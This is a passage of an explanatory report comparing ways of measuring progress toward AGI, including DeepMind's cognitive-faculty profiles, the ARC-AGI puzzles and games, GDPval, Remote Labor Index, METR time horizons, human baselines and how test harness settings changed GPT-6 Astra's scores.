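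The framework has eight basic faculties and two composite ones, problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the others. The table compares them with the domains of the earlier test.

| DeepMind's faculty | What it includes | Nearest equivalent in Hendrycks and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sounds and text | Visual and auditory processing; reading |
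| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Writing; voice; image generation |
| Attention | Concentrating on what matters and ignoring distractions | No separate domain |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Long-term memory storage |
| Memory | Keeping information over time, and discarding what is out of date | General knowledge; long-term storage and retrieval |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | On-the-spot reasoning; mathematics |
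| Metacognition | Knowing one's limits and noticing one's errors | No separate domain |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting habits, switching between tasks, working memory | Planning and adaptation; working memory |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions in a particular field | On-the-spot reasoning; mathematics |
| Social cognition (composite) | Reading other people, cooperating, negotiating | Theory of mind, worth 2 per cent |

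Speed has no row because DeepMind does not count it as a faculty. Burnell and colleagues want testers to record it, but they note that it depends partly on hardware and network connections. A very capable but slow system could therefore lose up to a tenth of its marks on the test that scores speed, yet show no weakness in its DeepMind profile. The two groups consulted much of the same psychology, but their lists of ten abilities differ quite a lot, so the research evidently leaves room for choice about which abilities to include.

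Burnell and colleagues set five requirements for the tasks:

- Each task should target a particular ability. A history quiz intended to test memory would not do so if the system could look up the answers online.
- The questions should be held out, which means that testers keep them private so that they cannot leak into a model's training data.
- An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.
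- The tasks should vary in difficulty for people. Some should be easy for people but hard for AI, and others should approach the limits of human ability.
- They should also vary in format, for example by mixing multiple-choice questions with open ones, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score.

Their protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, representative sample of adults. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

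The paper shows three such profiles, all for hypothetical systems. One has serious weaknesses, one beats the median person on every faculty, and one beats the best person in the sample on every faculty. The paper provides a taxonomy and a protocol but no measurements of real AI systems, so it isn't evidence that any model is near AGI or far from it. It also doesn't include the set of tasks, which Burnell and colleagues say they are building with academic researchers.

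### The Kaggle hackathon

To get more tasks, Google DeepMind held a public contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Burnell and colleagues asked entrants to design benchmarks for the five faculties that most lacked good ones: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The contest accepted entries from 17 March to 16 April 2026. Its $200,000 prize fund consisted of two $10,000 awards for each faculty and four grand prizes of $25,000. One entrant's account, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), describes the premise as a worry that general benchmarks do not separate recall from reasoning, so a high score may show only that a model has seen similar problems before.

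One example from the contest is Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of Turn Bench's two creators, describes the eight simple games it contains, each with 100 scenarios. In four games, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The target changes partway through, so a player who has started a farm may need to abandon it. In the other four, the player sends creatures into battle and has to work out from the results which types beat which.

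The games exposed some odd failures. In one, Claude Haiku put five days into a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been "a critical mistake", then concluded "I must finish what I started" and kept building. Another model, Qwen3-30B, found a winning match-up on its third turn but kept testing its other creatures until about turn 13, when the game reversed which types were effective. The creator attributes this second failure to both poor working memory and poor flexibility. That may be correct, but nobody could tell from a low score which of the two was at fault, which shows how hard it is to test one ability on its own.

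Turn Bench meets some of DeepMind's requirements better than others. Its battle games vary in ways that people handle easily and models do not, but the evidence for this is that five human testers found the games trivial, while DeepMind's protocol calls for a large, representative sample. Anyone can play the games online, so a developer could train a model on them unless whoever runs the test keeps the scored scenarios private. The creator also acknowledges that Turn Bench does not resemble the work people want models to do and has not been shown to give stable results when the wording of the prompts changes.

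The grand prizes are less well documented. According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, one went to the company Eros GenAI for GAUGE, a benchmark that tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The article also repeats complaints from an online forum that AI had plainly written another winning entry. This is weak evidence about the contest, because the article is an opinion piece that promotes a type of software and does not identify the entry. Even if the complaint is true, an AI-written benchmark could still be good, but someone would need to check that it measures the ability in its title.

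Uncertainty is a good example of why that check is necessary. If a tester asks a model how confident it is, the number it gives might have no connection with how it acts. Turn Bench's creator considered using bets instead. Suppose a correct answer wins $1, a wrong answer loses $4, and declining to answer costs nothing. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect to win *p* − 4(1 − *p*) dollars by answering, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.8. By changing the stakes and watching when the model declines, a tester can estimate how confident it is. The method assumes that the model tries to maximize its average winnings, so a cautious model would look less confident than it was.

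On 24 November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) announced DeepMind's next Kaggle benchmark, which has the same name. The benchmark uses 544 prompts to test how reliably language models answer simple everyday questions. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reported that it came with a second hackathon, which offered $50,000 for tasks that the best models still fail. Reliability matters for every faculty, but testing it does not produce a profile. The first hackathon could not produce one on its own either, because it covered only five of the ten faculties and left entrants to find their own human testers.

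### Whether human abilities separate in machines

Both frameworks assume that a test of an ability in people will measure the same ability in a machine. Psychologists treat Raven's matrices as a test of induction because of how people's scores on them correlate with their scores on other tests. That evidence may not apply to a language model, which learned differently and may solve the puzzles by a different method.

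The results for GPT-4 and GPT-5 give some reason for doubt. People who are strong in one mental ability tend to be strong in others. GPT-5 is excellent at mathematics but can't store new memories, a combination that in a person would mean severe amnesia. So these two abilities can separate in machines, as they can in people with brain damage. Other abilities are harder to separate. GPT-4 earned full marks for textual working memory, yet Hendrycks and colleagues attribute some of the marks it lost in reading and proofreading to imprecise working memory. Either the working-memory tasks were too easy to reveal the weakness, or the reading tasks depended on something else.

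A machine can also pass a test in a way that people cannot. Developers often make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it a huge amount of text to read at once, such as all the code in a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and think it creates a false impression of generality, partly because it takes a lot of computation and fails when a task takes weeks. Burnell and colleagues instead judge a system by what it accomplishes, whatever the mechanism, and prefer to test it together with its built-in tools. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether a system had passed a memory test if it remembered yesterday's conversation only because its software pasted in the transcript.

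Researchers can test the assumption more directly by running a factor analysis on AI models, treating each model as a person taking the tests. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this with 591 language models and 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, as people do. But knowledge merged with reading and writing into a single factor, while CHC theory treats them as separate abilities. Burnell and different colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

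The two studies did not reproduce the human map, but they could not have refuted it either. A factor analysis cannot find an ability that none of its tests measures, and these tests were almost entirely text-based. The models were also much less independent of one another than a thousand people would be, since many models are modified copies of the same few originals. A general factor in models may have a simpler explanation than general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues cite evidence that many capabilities correlate closely with the computing power used in training, which would make large models better than small ones at nearly everything.

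How much this assumption matters depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know whether a system can do everything people can do may use either map as a checklist. A system that fails at planning tasks most adults can manage falls short, whether or not planning is a distinct ability inside it. The assumption becomes essential when someone uses a profile to explain or predict a failure, such as arguing that a system with a low planning score will be bad at running a long project. Burnell and colleagues think this prediction is likely, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate such links. Turn Bench's creator makes the same point by contrasting AI systems with people, for whom decades of research connect test scores with success at work. For now, a company that needs an AI to run a long project should give more weight to the AI's performance on a trial project than to its planning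 score.

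## Choosing tasks that require new learning or real work

A trial project tests a system without anyone first deciding which mental abilities the work requires. Several research groups have built benchmarks this way from tasks that people do for a living. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, instead proposed puzzles that nobody could practise for, so that a system could solve them only by learning something new.

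Chollet was wary of basing AI tests on a list of human abilities. Psychologists still disagree about how many abilities there are, and he thought existing lists could at best serve as inspiration. He would also leave out reading and writing, which make up a tenth of the total score in Hendrycks and colleagues' test, because people learn them through experience.

### Why skill is not enough

Someone who plays chess well must have learned to, so we can reasonably infer that they are good at learning. Chollet argues that the same inference fails for machines, because a developer can give a program skill without making it good at learning. The developer can write human knowledge into the program, as the engineers behind the chess computer Deep Blue did, or supply enormous amounts of practice. In the extreme case, a program could store the right move for millions of situations in a video game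 and look up the closest match each time. With enough data, it would play very well but be useless at anything else.

His real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

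Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it has not met before. His full formula has several weights, but its core is an average, over many tasks, of this fraction:

difficulty of the new situations ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems become equally good at an unfamiliar card game, and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 10 units of practice and the other needs 90. The denominator, knowledge plus practice, is 20 for the first and 100 for the second, so by this measure the first is five times as intelligent on this task.

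Nobody knows how to measure these units in practice, and Chollet concedes that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge would be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. Comparing them with people therefore requires tasks that depend on what humans seem to know almost from birth: that objects hold together, that some things pursue goals, how to count small numbers, and some basic geometry.

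*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue written in reply to Chollet, expresses doubt that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, but treats efficient learning as one sign of it. Chollet presents his definition as a useful target for research and allows that others may be valid. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system, for example, would care much more about its accuracy than about how many cases it needed to learn from.

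### A grid puzzle

Chollet published 1,000 puzzles with his paper and called them the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and every puzzle has a different rule. The solver then receives the first grid of a new pair and has to draw the second.

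In one puzzle, the first grid in each pair contains several small objects, some of them repeated, and the second shows only the most common object. Suppose this object is also the largest in the first pair, so the solver can't yet tell whether the rule is about number or size. If the most common object in the second pair is a small one, the rule can't be about size. The solver can then check the number rule against the third pair, count the objects in the test grid, and draw the most common one on a blank grid after working out that grid's height and width. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, and the rules now allow two.

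The score is the percentage of puzzles solved. Every solver sees the same few examples of each rule, so if solvers also start with similar knowledge, the denominator of the fraction above is about the same for all of them. A solver that gets more puzzles right is then learning more from the same experience. The argument fails if some solvers have practised on thousands of similar puzzles beforehand.

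### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes one called ls20, in which the player moves around a map and has to bring a symbol to another object. The symbol must first go through various changes to match that object. Nobody explains these rules to the player. A model receives a picture of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a short message saying that it is playing a game and should try to win. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell each turn.

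A sensible player might start by pressing each key to see what moves, then walk into the other objects, notice that one changes the symbol, and guess that the aim is to make two symbols match. Later levels require the player to combine these discoveries, so someone who got through the first level by luck would probably get stuck.

Some of the games in the 2025 preview turned out to be vulnerable to random search. StochasticGoose, the system that won the preview contest, scored 12.58 per cent by learning which actions changed the picture and trying a great many of them, using about 256,000 actions in total. For the final version, the designers required that random play win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. They were more lenient about first levels, which serve as tutorials. For example, random play beats the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries.

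The score also penalises guessing, because it depends on the number of actions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) scores each level by dividing the human number of actions by the system's number and squaring the result. The human number is roughly the median among people who completed the level. Later levels count for more. Here is an invented result for a game with five levels.

| Level | Weight | Human actions | System's actions | Level score |
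|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0% |

The weighted total is 100 + 200 + 75 + 100 + 0 = 475. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 15, gives a score of about 32 per cent for the game. The system completed four of the five levels, so counting completed levels alone would have given it 80 per cent. The overall benchmark score is the average of its scores on all the games.

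Testers stop a system once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. This has little effect on its score, since completing the level at that point would earn only 4 per cent.

The paper's text and formula give different limits on the extra credit a system gets for beating the human number, which matters to anyone reproducing the scores. In the text, a level can score at most 115 per cent, but the formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132 per cent. The discrepancy has little effect on the scores because extra credit can only make up for weaker levels in the same game.

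This rule counts only moves, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. In one test, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, according to ARC Prize, but it cost much more than the human players. The run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games, whereas the players received about $13 per game attempted, plus a small bonus for winning. In his 2019 paper, Chollet mentions computing, time and energy as other kinds of efficiency that a comparison could use.

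ARC Prize had expected action counts to distinguish AI from people even after AI learned to win, because it thought models would need to explore more. Brute-force systems did, but the best models tended either to miss how a game worked or to work it out and then play about as efficiently as people. For these models, counting actions therefore seems to add less to a record of wins and losses than ARC Prize had hoped.

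### How each version gave way to the next

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. In the first public contest, in 2020, the winner solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Simply making language models larger did little to improve on this. Progress came in 2024 from systems that adapt while working on a puzzle. One method, which briefly retrains a model on each new puzzle's examples, reached 53.5 per cent. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored higher, and Sam Altman was referring to it when he cited a score of 87.5 per cent.

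ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format, but its rules had more steps. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains that each step depends on the result of the one before, so a solver can hardly skip any. People averaged about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24 per cent. By December, ARC Prize (2025) had verified scores of 37.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro with added software that made it check and revise its answers.

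Around the same time, ARC Prize found signs that models had trained on puzzles like ARC's. Models receive the grids as numbers, and the test instructions did not mention ARC or specify which colour each number represented. Gemini 3's reasoning nevertheless matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC does. The designers suspected that training on very large numbers of similar puzzles had made the test easier, though they could not tell whether any company had done this deliberately or how much it had helped. Chollet had warned in 2019 against benchmark tasks for which developers can generate new examples at will. This had become easy for ARC, because a developer could use a model to invent and solve puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the correct ones.

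ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 with only 25 public games and 110 private ones that deliberately work differently. At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic still scored below 1 per cent when ARC Prize analysed 160 of their runs, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model had been losing track of its earlier reasoning between moves. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score when it used OpenAI's own memory features.

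ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contests on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25 per cent. The winning score on ARC-AGI-3 was 72.56 per cent, and its $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed. Among commercial models, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features, and Claude Fable 5.2 led under ARC Prize's standard conditions with 81.2 per cent.

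The contest entries' scores need a different interpretation from the commercial scores. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. For the grid puzzles, several AI agents independently write programs that might transform the grids, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. For the games, each agent tries a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules, then records in a file what it has confirmed and ruled out. This is a good description of learning, but a person designed the procedure specifically for these contests, so some of the credit belongs to the designer. Chollet originally made this complaint about chess computers. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper accepts it and says the main leaderboard is intended to discount systems prepared specially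 for the test.

A system can also score well without being able to do much else. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 adjustable numbers. It has no prior training and learns each puzzle from that puzzle's examples alone, yet it solves 20 per cent of an ARC-AGI-1 set. By Chollet's definition this is impressively efficient learning, since the network starts with so little, but the network can't hold a conversation or add up a bill. The definition allows for this because it always measures intelligence over a stated range of tasks, in this case puzzles made of coloured grids.

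AI systems took about five years to beat the first version of ARC-AGI, less than two to beat the second, and about six months to beat the third. This suggests rapid progress, although companies also put far more money and attention into the later versions. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and wants it to test whether AI can come up with new ideas. The tasks in earlier versions were meant to be easy for ordinary people, which may be hard to combine with the new goal because most people don't find inventing things easy.

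### Work that professionals are paid for

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and the company's researchers published a test of such work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they selected the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation qualified as mostly digital if an AI model classified at least 60 per cent of its tasks as digital, weighted by importance and frequency. The 44 selected occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

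They then recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience in these jobs to write tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them. The researchers estimate that the average task takes an expert seven hours. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours for the 220 public tasks, so a minority of long tasks probably pulls up the average.

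An expert in the same occupation compares the model's product with the human one without being told which is which. The researchers ran each model three times on each of the 220 tasks and had three experts grade every result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, with work rated as good as the professional's or better in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

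These percentages count ties as well as wins, so a model can pass 50 per cent and still lose more often than it wins. With 40 wins, 15 ties and 45 losses, for example, it would score 55 per cent. The percentages also don't show how bad the losses were, since a clumsy slide and a dangerous dose of medicine both count as one loss.

The grading was not completely blind. The researchers acknowledge that experts might have recognised some models by their style, and Grok's responses sometimes included its name. Two experts grading the same work agreed 71 per cent of the time, so personal taste could have had a large effect on the grades. OpenAI also built an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time, but the researchers don't consider it a full substitute for expert grading.

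*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test, using 240 whole projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The paper came mainly from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. The projects cover fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis, and typically took the freelancers more than ten hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at publication, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects, or about six.

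The results of these two October 2025 studies are compatible, even though one suggests that AI was close to matching professionals and the other that it could do almost none of their work. The freelance projects were longer, and many depended on video or three-dimensional design, whereas GDPval's tasks were mostly office work with everything the model needed attached. Neither set is a random sample of paid work, so neither percentage is an estimate of the share of the economy that AI could take over. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested in both studies.

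### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, summarises performance as a length of time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR recorded how long skilled people took to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software. They gave the same tasks to AI models and calculated how the chance of success fell as the tasks got longer. The task length at which a model succeeds half the time is its 50 per cent time horizon.

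Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of each of these lengths:

| Time a skilled person needs | Tasks the model completes |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 of 10 |
| 30 minutes | 7 of 10 |
| 1 hour | 5 of 10 |
| 2 hours | 3 of 10 |
| 4 hours | 1 of 10 |

The researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. If *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. For the results in the table, the best fit has *h* at one hour and *b* at about 1. The 80 per cent horizon on the same curve is only 23 minutes, which is the relevant figure for a user who needs that reliability. For an eight-hour task, the predicted chance of success is about 5 per cent.

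A horizon of one hour refers to the time a person would need to do the task. The model itself might finish in two minutes or run all night.

Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2025 METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. These numbers are too old to describe current models, but the second one shows a problem that gets worse as models improve. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from under two hours to over twenty, mainly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. If a model completes nearly every task in the set, the task length at which it would fail half the time is beyond the longest tasks, and researchers can only estimate it by extending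 the curve.

METR also warns against applying the horizon to work in general. Its tasks are mostly in programming and related fields, and a computer can usually score them. They have clearer goals and involve fewer people than most real projects. The human times often come from capable people who are new to the problem. An employee who knows the company's code might finish the same job much faster, so a model with a four-hour horizon might only match what that employee does in one hour.

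### What the tasks leave out

A near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a model meets one part of ARC Prize's definition of AGI, the ability to learn something unfamiliar from little experience. It is weak evidence that the model meets the standard in OpenAI's charter, because playing these games is not economically valuable work. GDPval is better evidence for OpenAI's standard than for ARC Prize's. A model could do well on it by having seen thousands of similar reports in training, which Chollet would call bought skill. An employer might not mind if future reports closely resembled current ones.

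The games are also simpler than most settings where people have to learn, because their rules and goals are fixed. In a game where the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, one careful experiment can be enough to learn that effect. A shopkeeper who changes a price and sells more that week can't tell whether the price or something else, such as the weather, was responsible. Each game also has a definite way to win, even if players aren't told what it is, while a manager may have to decide whether a project is worth finishing at all.

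In 2019, Chollet acknowledged as a weakness of ARC that nobody had established whether its scores predict success at anything else. He called his own claims for the test "highly speculative" and compared them to the psychologist Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that research on chess would explain human thought. Solving chess turned out to require none of the general abilities that people use to play it. ARC could turn out the same way, but it has an advantage over chess because ARC Prize can keep writing new games that work differently.

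The work-based tests cover a narrower range of work than their names suggest. GDPval calculated wages for 831 occupations and tested 44. It left out physical work and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, private personal data, specialised commercial software or conversations with other people. Every request includes the full context, although working out what the client wants is often a large part of the job. When some of this context was removed, the model tested did worse. *Joules-to-GDP* describes a newer set of 83 tasks that adds 36 occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. These tasks are longer, with a median of four hours, but there are only about two for each new occupation.

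All these designers also had to choose tasks that someone could grade, which probably makes AI look more capable than it is. Chollet and colleagues argue that today's systems can reliably automate work when the model already has enough knowledge of the field and there is a dependable way to check the answers. Companies can train their models with the same kinds of checks that researchers can use to build benchmarks, so the tasks that are easiest to test tend to be the ones that AI learns best.

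Expert grading reduces this bias but is slow. Each GDPval comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model takes roughly 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person. Experts can also only grade a finished product, so they can't easily grade a year of good management or a strategy whose results won't be clear for a decade. Anyone who builds a benchmark from real work should therefore publish the kinds of task they rejected as too hard to grade and estimate how much of the job those tasks make up.

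A single test can also measure both learning and work. Chollet suggested training a system on one game and then measuring how much practice it needs to master new games of the same type. A similar test for work could place a system in an unfamiliar company, with its own forms and rules, and count how many corrections it needs before it does the job as well as a new employee.

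## Running the test: human comparison groups, fixed conditions and repeat runs

To judge whether a system does a job as well as a new employee, testers must decide which employees to compare it with, what help each side may use and how many times to repeat the comparison. These decisions can change a score as much as switching models.

### Which people to compare with

Suppose a system translates French contracts into English and scores 70 out of 100, while the median professional translator scores 80. DeepMind's 2023 grid compares systems with adults who have the relevant skill and requires at least median performance for level 2, so this system would not reach that level. If the testers had instead recruited British adults at random, most of them couldn't have read the contracts, and the system would have beaten nearly all of them with the same score.

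Burnell and colleagues recommend comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They want to capture the full range of human ability, but also to predict how systems will do in real situations, which often require abilities that people develop fully only in adulthood and through formal education. This sample suits DeepMind's ten faculties, because nearly every adult uses attention and memory all day. It would be a poor choice for tests on contracts or surgery, because most people would score close to zero and beating them would prove little.

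Sample size matters most at high percentiles. In a sample of 100 people, the 99th percentile depends on one person's score, and that person may have done unusually badly that day. The sample also has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of including nobody from the top 1 per cent of the population. A sample of 1,000 should include about ten such people, and the chance of including none is roughly 1 in 23,000.

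Large samples of skilled people are expensive. The average GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours, so having 1,000 professionals do the same task would take 7,000 hours, or three and a half years of one person's work. This is probably why tests of real work usually compare a model with one professional per task. That comparison can show how often the model wins, but not whether it ranks at the 90th or the 99th percentile of professionals.

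Even if a system reached the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures everything people can do. They mention a stricter test, matching the best person in the sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. This problem is worse for the top level of the 2023 grid, "better than all people". Tournaments have identified the best chess players, but nobody knows who the best person is at most other mental tasks.

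### The players behind ARC-AGI-3

The human scores for ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, come from an unusually large study of 458 people, described in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The participants came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They varied in age, job, income and education, but ARC Prize did not try to match them to the wider population. Each person had one attempt at each game, which they had never seen before. Nobody mentioned ARC Prize or AI to them. They received about $130 plus $5 for every game they finished, although ARC Prize's later article on GPT-6 Astra puts the basic payment at $115.

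ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one, usually out of about ten who tried it. ARC Prize revised or left out games that proved too hard, so the 100 per cent follows from how it selected the games. Among the 25 public games, all ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Altogether, players finished a game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. They tried about nine games in a session, with roughly ten minutes for each, so some who failed might have succeeded with more time.

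ARC Prize had used a similar rule for the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that nine or ten people attempted each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept it if two of them solved it within two tries. The technical paper for that test gives an average success rate of 75 per cent. According to the post, this figure probably does not describe the puzzles used for scoring, because the large public set seems to dominate the average.

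Each ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on a human action count, and the choice of that count can affect the score a great deal. Suppose ten people try a level. Seven finish it, in 20, 24, 30, 36, 44, 60 and 90 actions, and three never do. An AI system finishes it in 48. The level's score is the square of the ratio of the human count to the system's count.

| Human number | Actions | System's score |
|---|---|---|
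| The second-best player | 24 | 25% |
| The median of the seven who finished | 36 | 56% |
| The median of all ten, with those who failed counted as slowest | 52 | Over 100% |

ARC Prize first used the second-best player as its human baseline, then switched to the median of the players who finished, because one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. At the same time, it raised the maximum score for a level. It reports that the two changes together added only about half a percentage point to overall scores.

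The forum post *momom2's Shortform* calls the claim that people solve everything and AI almost nothing "basically p-hacking", meaning adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. This is partly right, because ARC Prize chose games that some people could finish and ignores everyone who failed when it sets the human score. But it has published its rules and a record of every human move in the public games, so anyone can calculate a different human score. OpenAI did this and estimated that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

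A score of 100 per cent therefore represents the typical successful player, not the typical person. The difference matters less for GPT-6 Astra, which beat the human number on almost every level and used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average, according to ARC Prize. It matters a lot for a weaker model, because a reader who took 100 per cent as average human performance would think a model scoring 40 per cent was far behind the public, when it was quite close.

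People and models received the games in different forms, although ARC Prize says the information was identical. People saw the game on a screen. According to OpenAI, models receive each picture as text, with 4,096 values for a grid of 64 by 64 cells. This probably makes the games harder for the models, although it does not seem to have held Astra back much.

### Two settings and two scores for Astra

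A model's harness is the software around it during a test, which determines what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it may use. ARC Prize originally gave every model on its official leaderboard the same plain harness, because it wanted to discount software prepared specially for the test. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* supports this concern. It reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on an already known game with a handmade harness, but 0.5 per cent on the whole benchmark.

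OpenAI challenged the plain harness in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent. Its researchers watched the model play and saw it spend a long time on each action while making little progress. They blamed two features of the harness. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a list of past moves and some brief notes, and it discarded the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every turn, and in long games it lost track of what it had already tried.

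OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, a method called compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that these settings better reflect how the model performs for customers, because it uses the same ones in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex.

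When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model selects which notes to carry forward. The other, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
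|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two best-known scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different levels of reasoning effort. The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Effort made a large difference to the score without the adapter and very little with it. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did in the standard harness at maximum effort.

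Strangely, the table shows that Astra did twice as well in the standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Perhaps a little thinking led the model to write worse notes, or perhaps the low-effort run was unlucky. There is only one score for each setting, so we cannot tell which explanation is right.

The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies. It also reflects ARC Prize's belief that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own visible notes. ARC Prize plans to keep publishing both scores, with the conditions clearly labelled.

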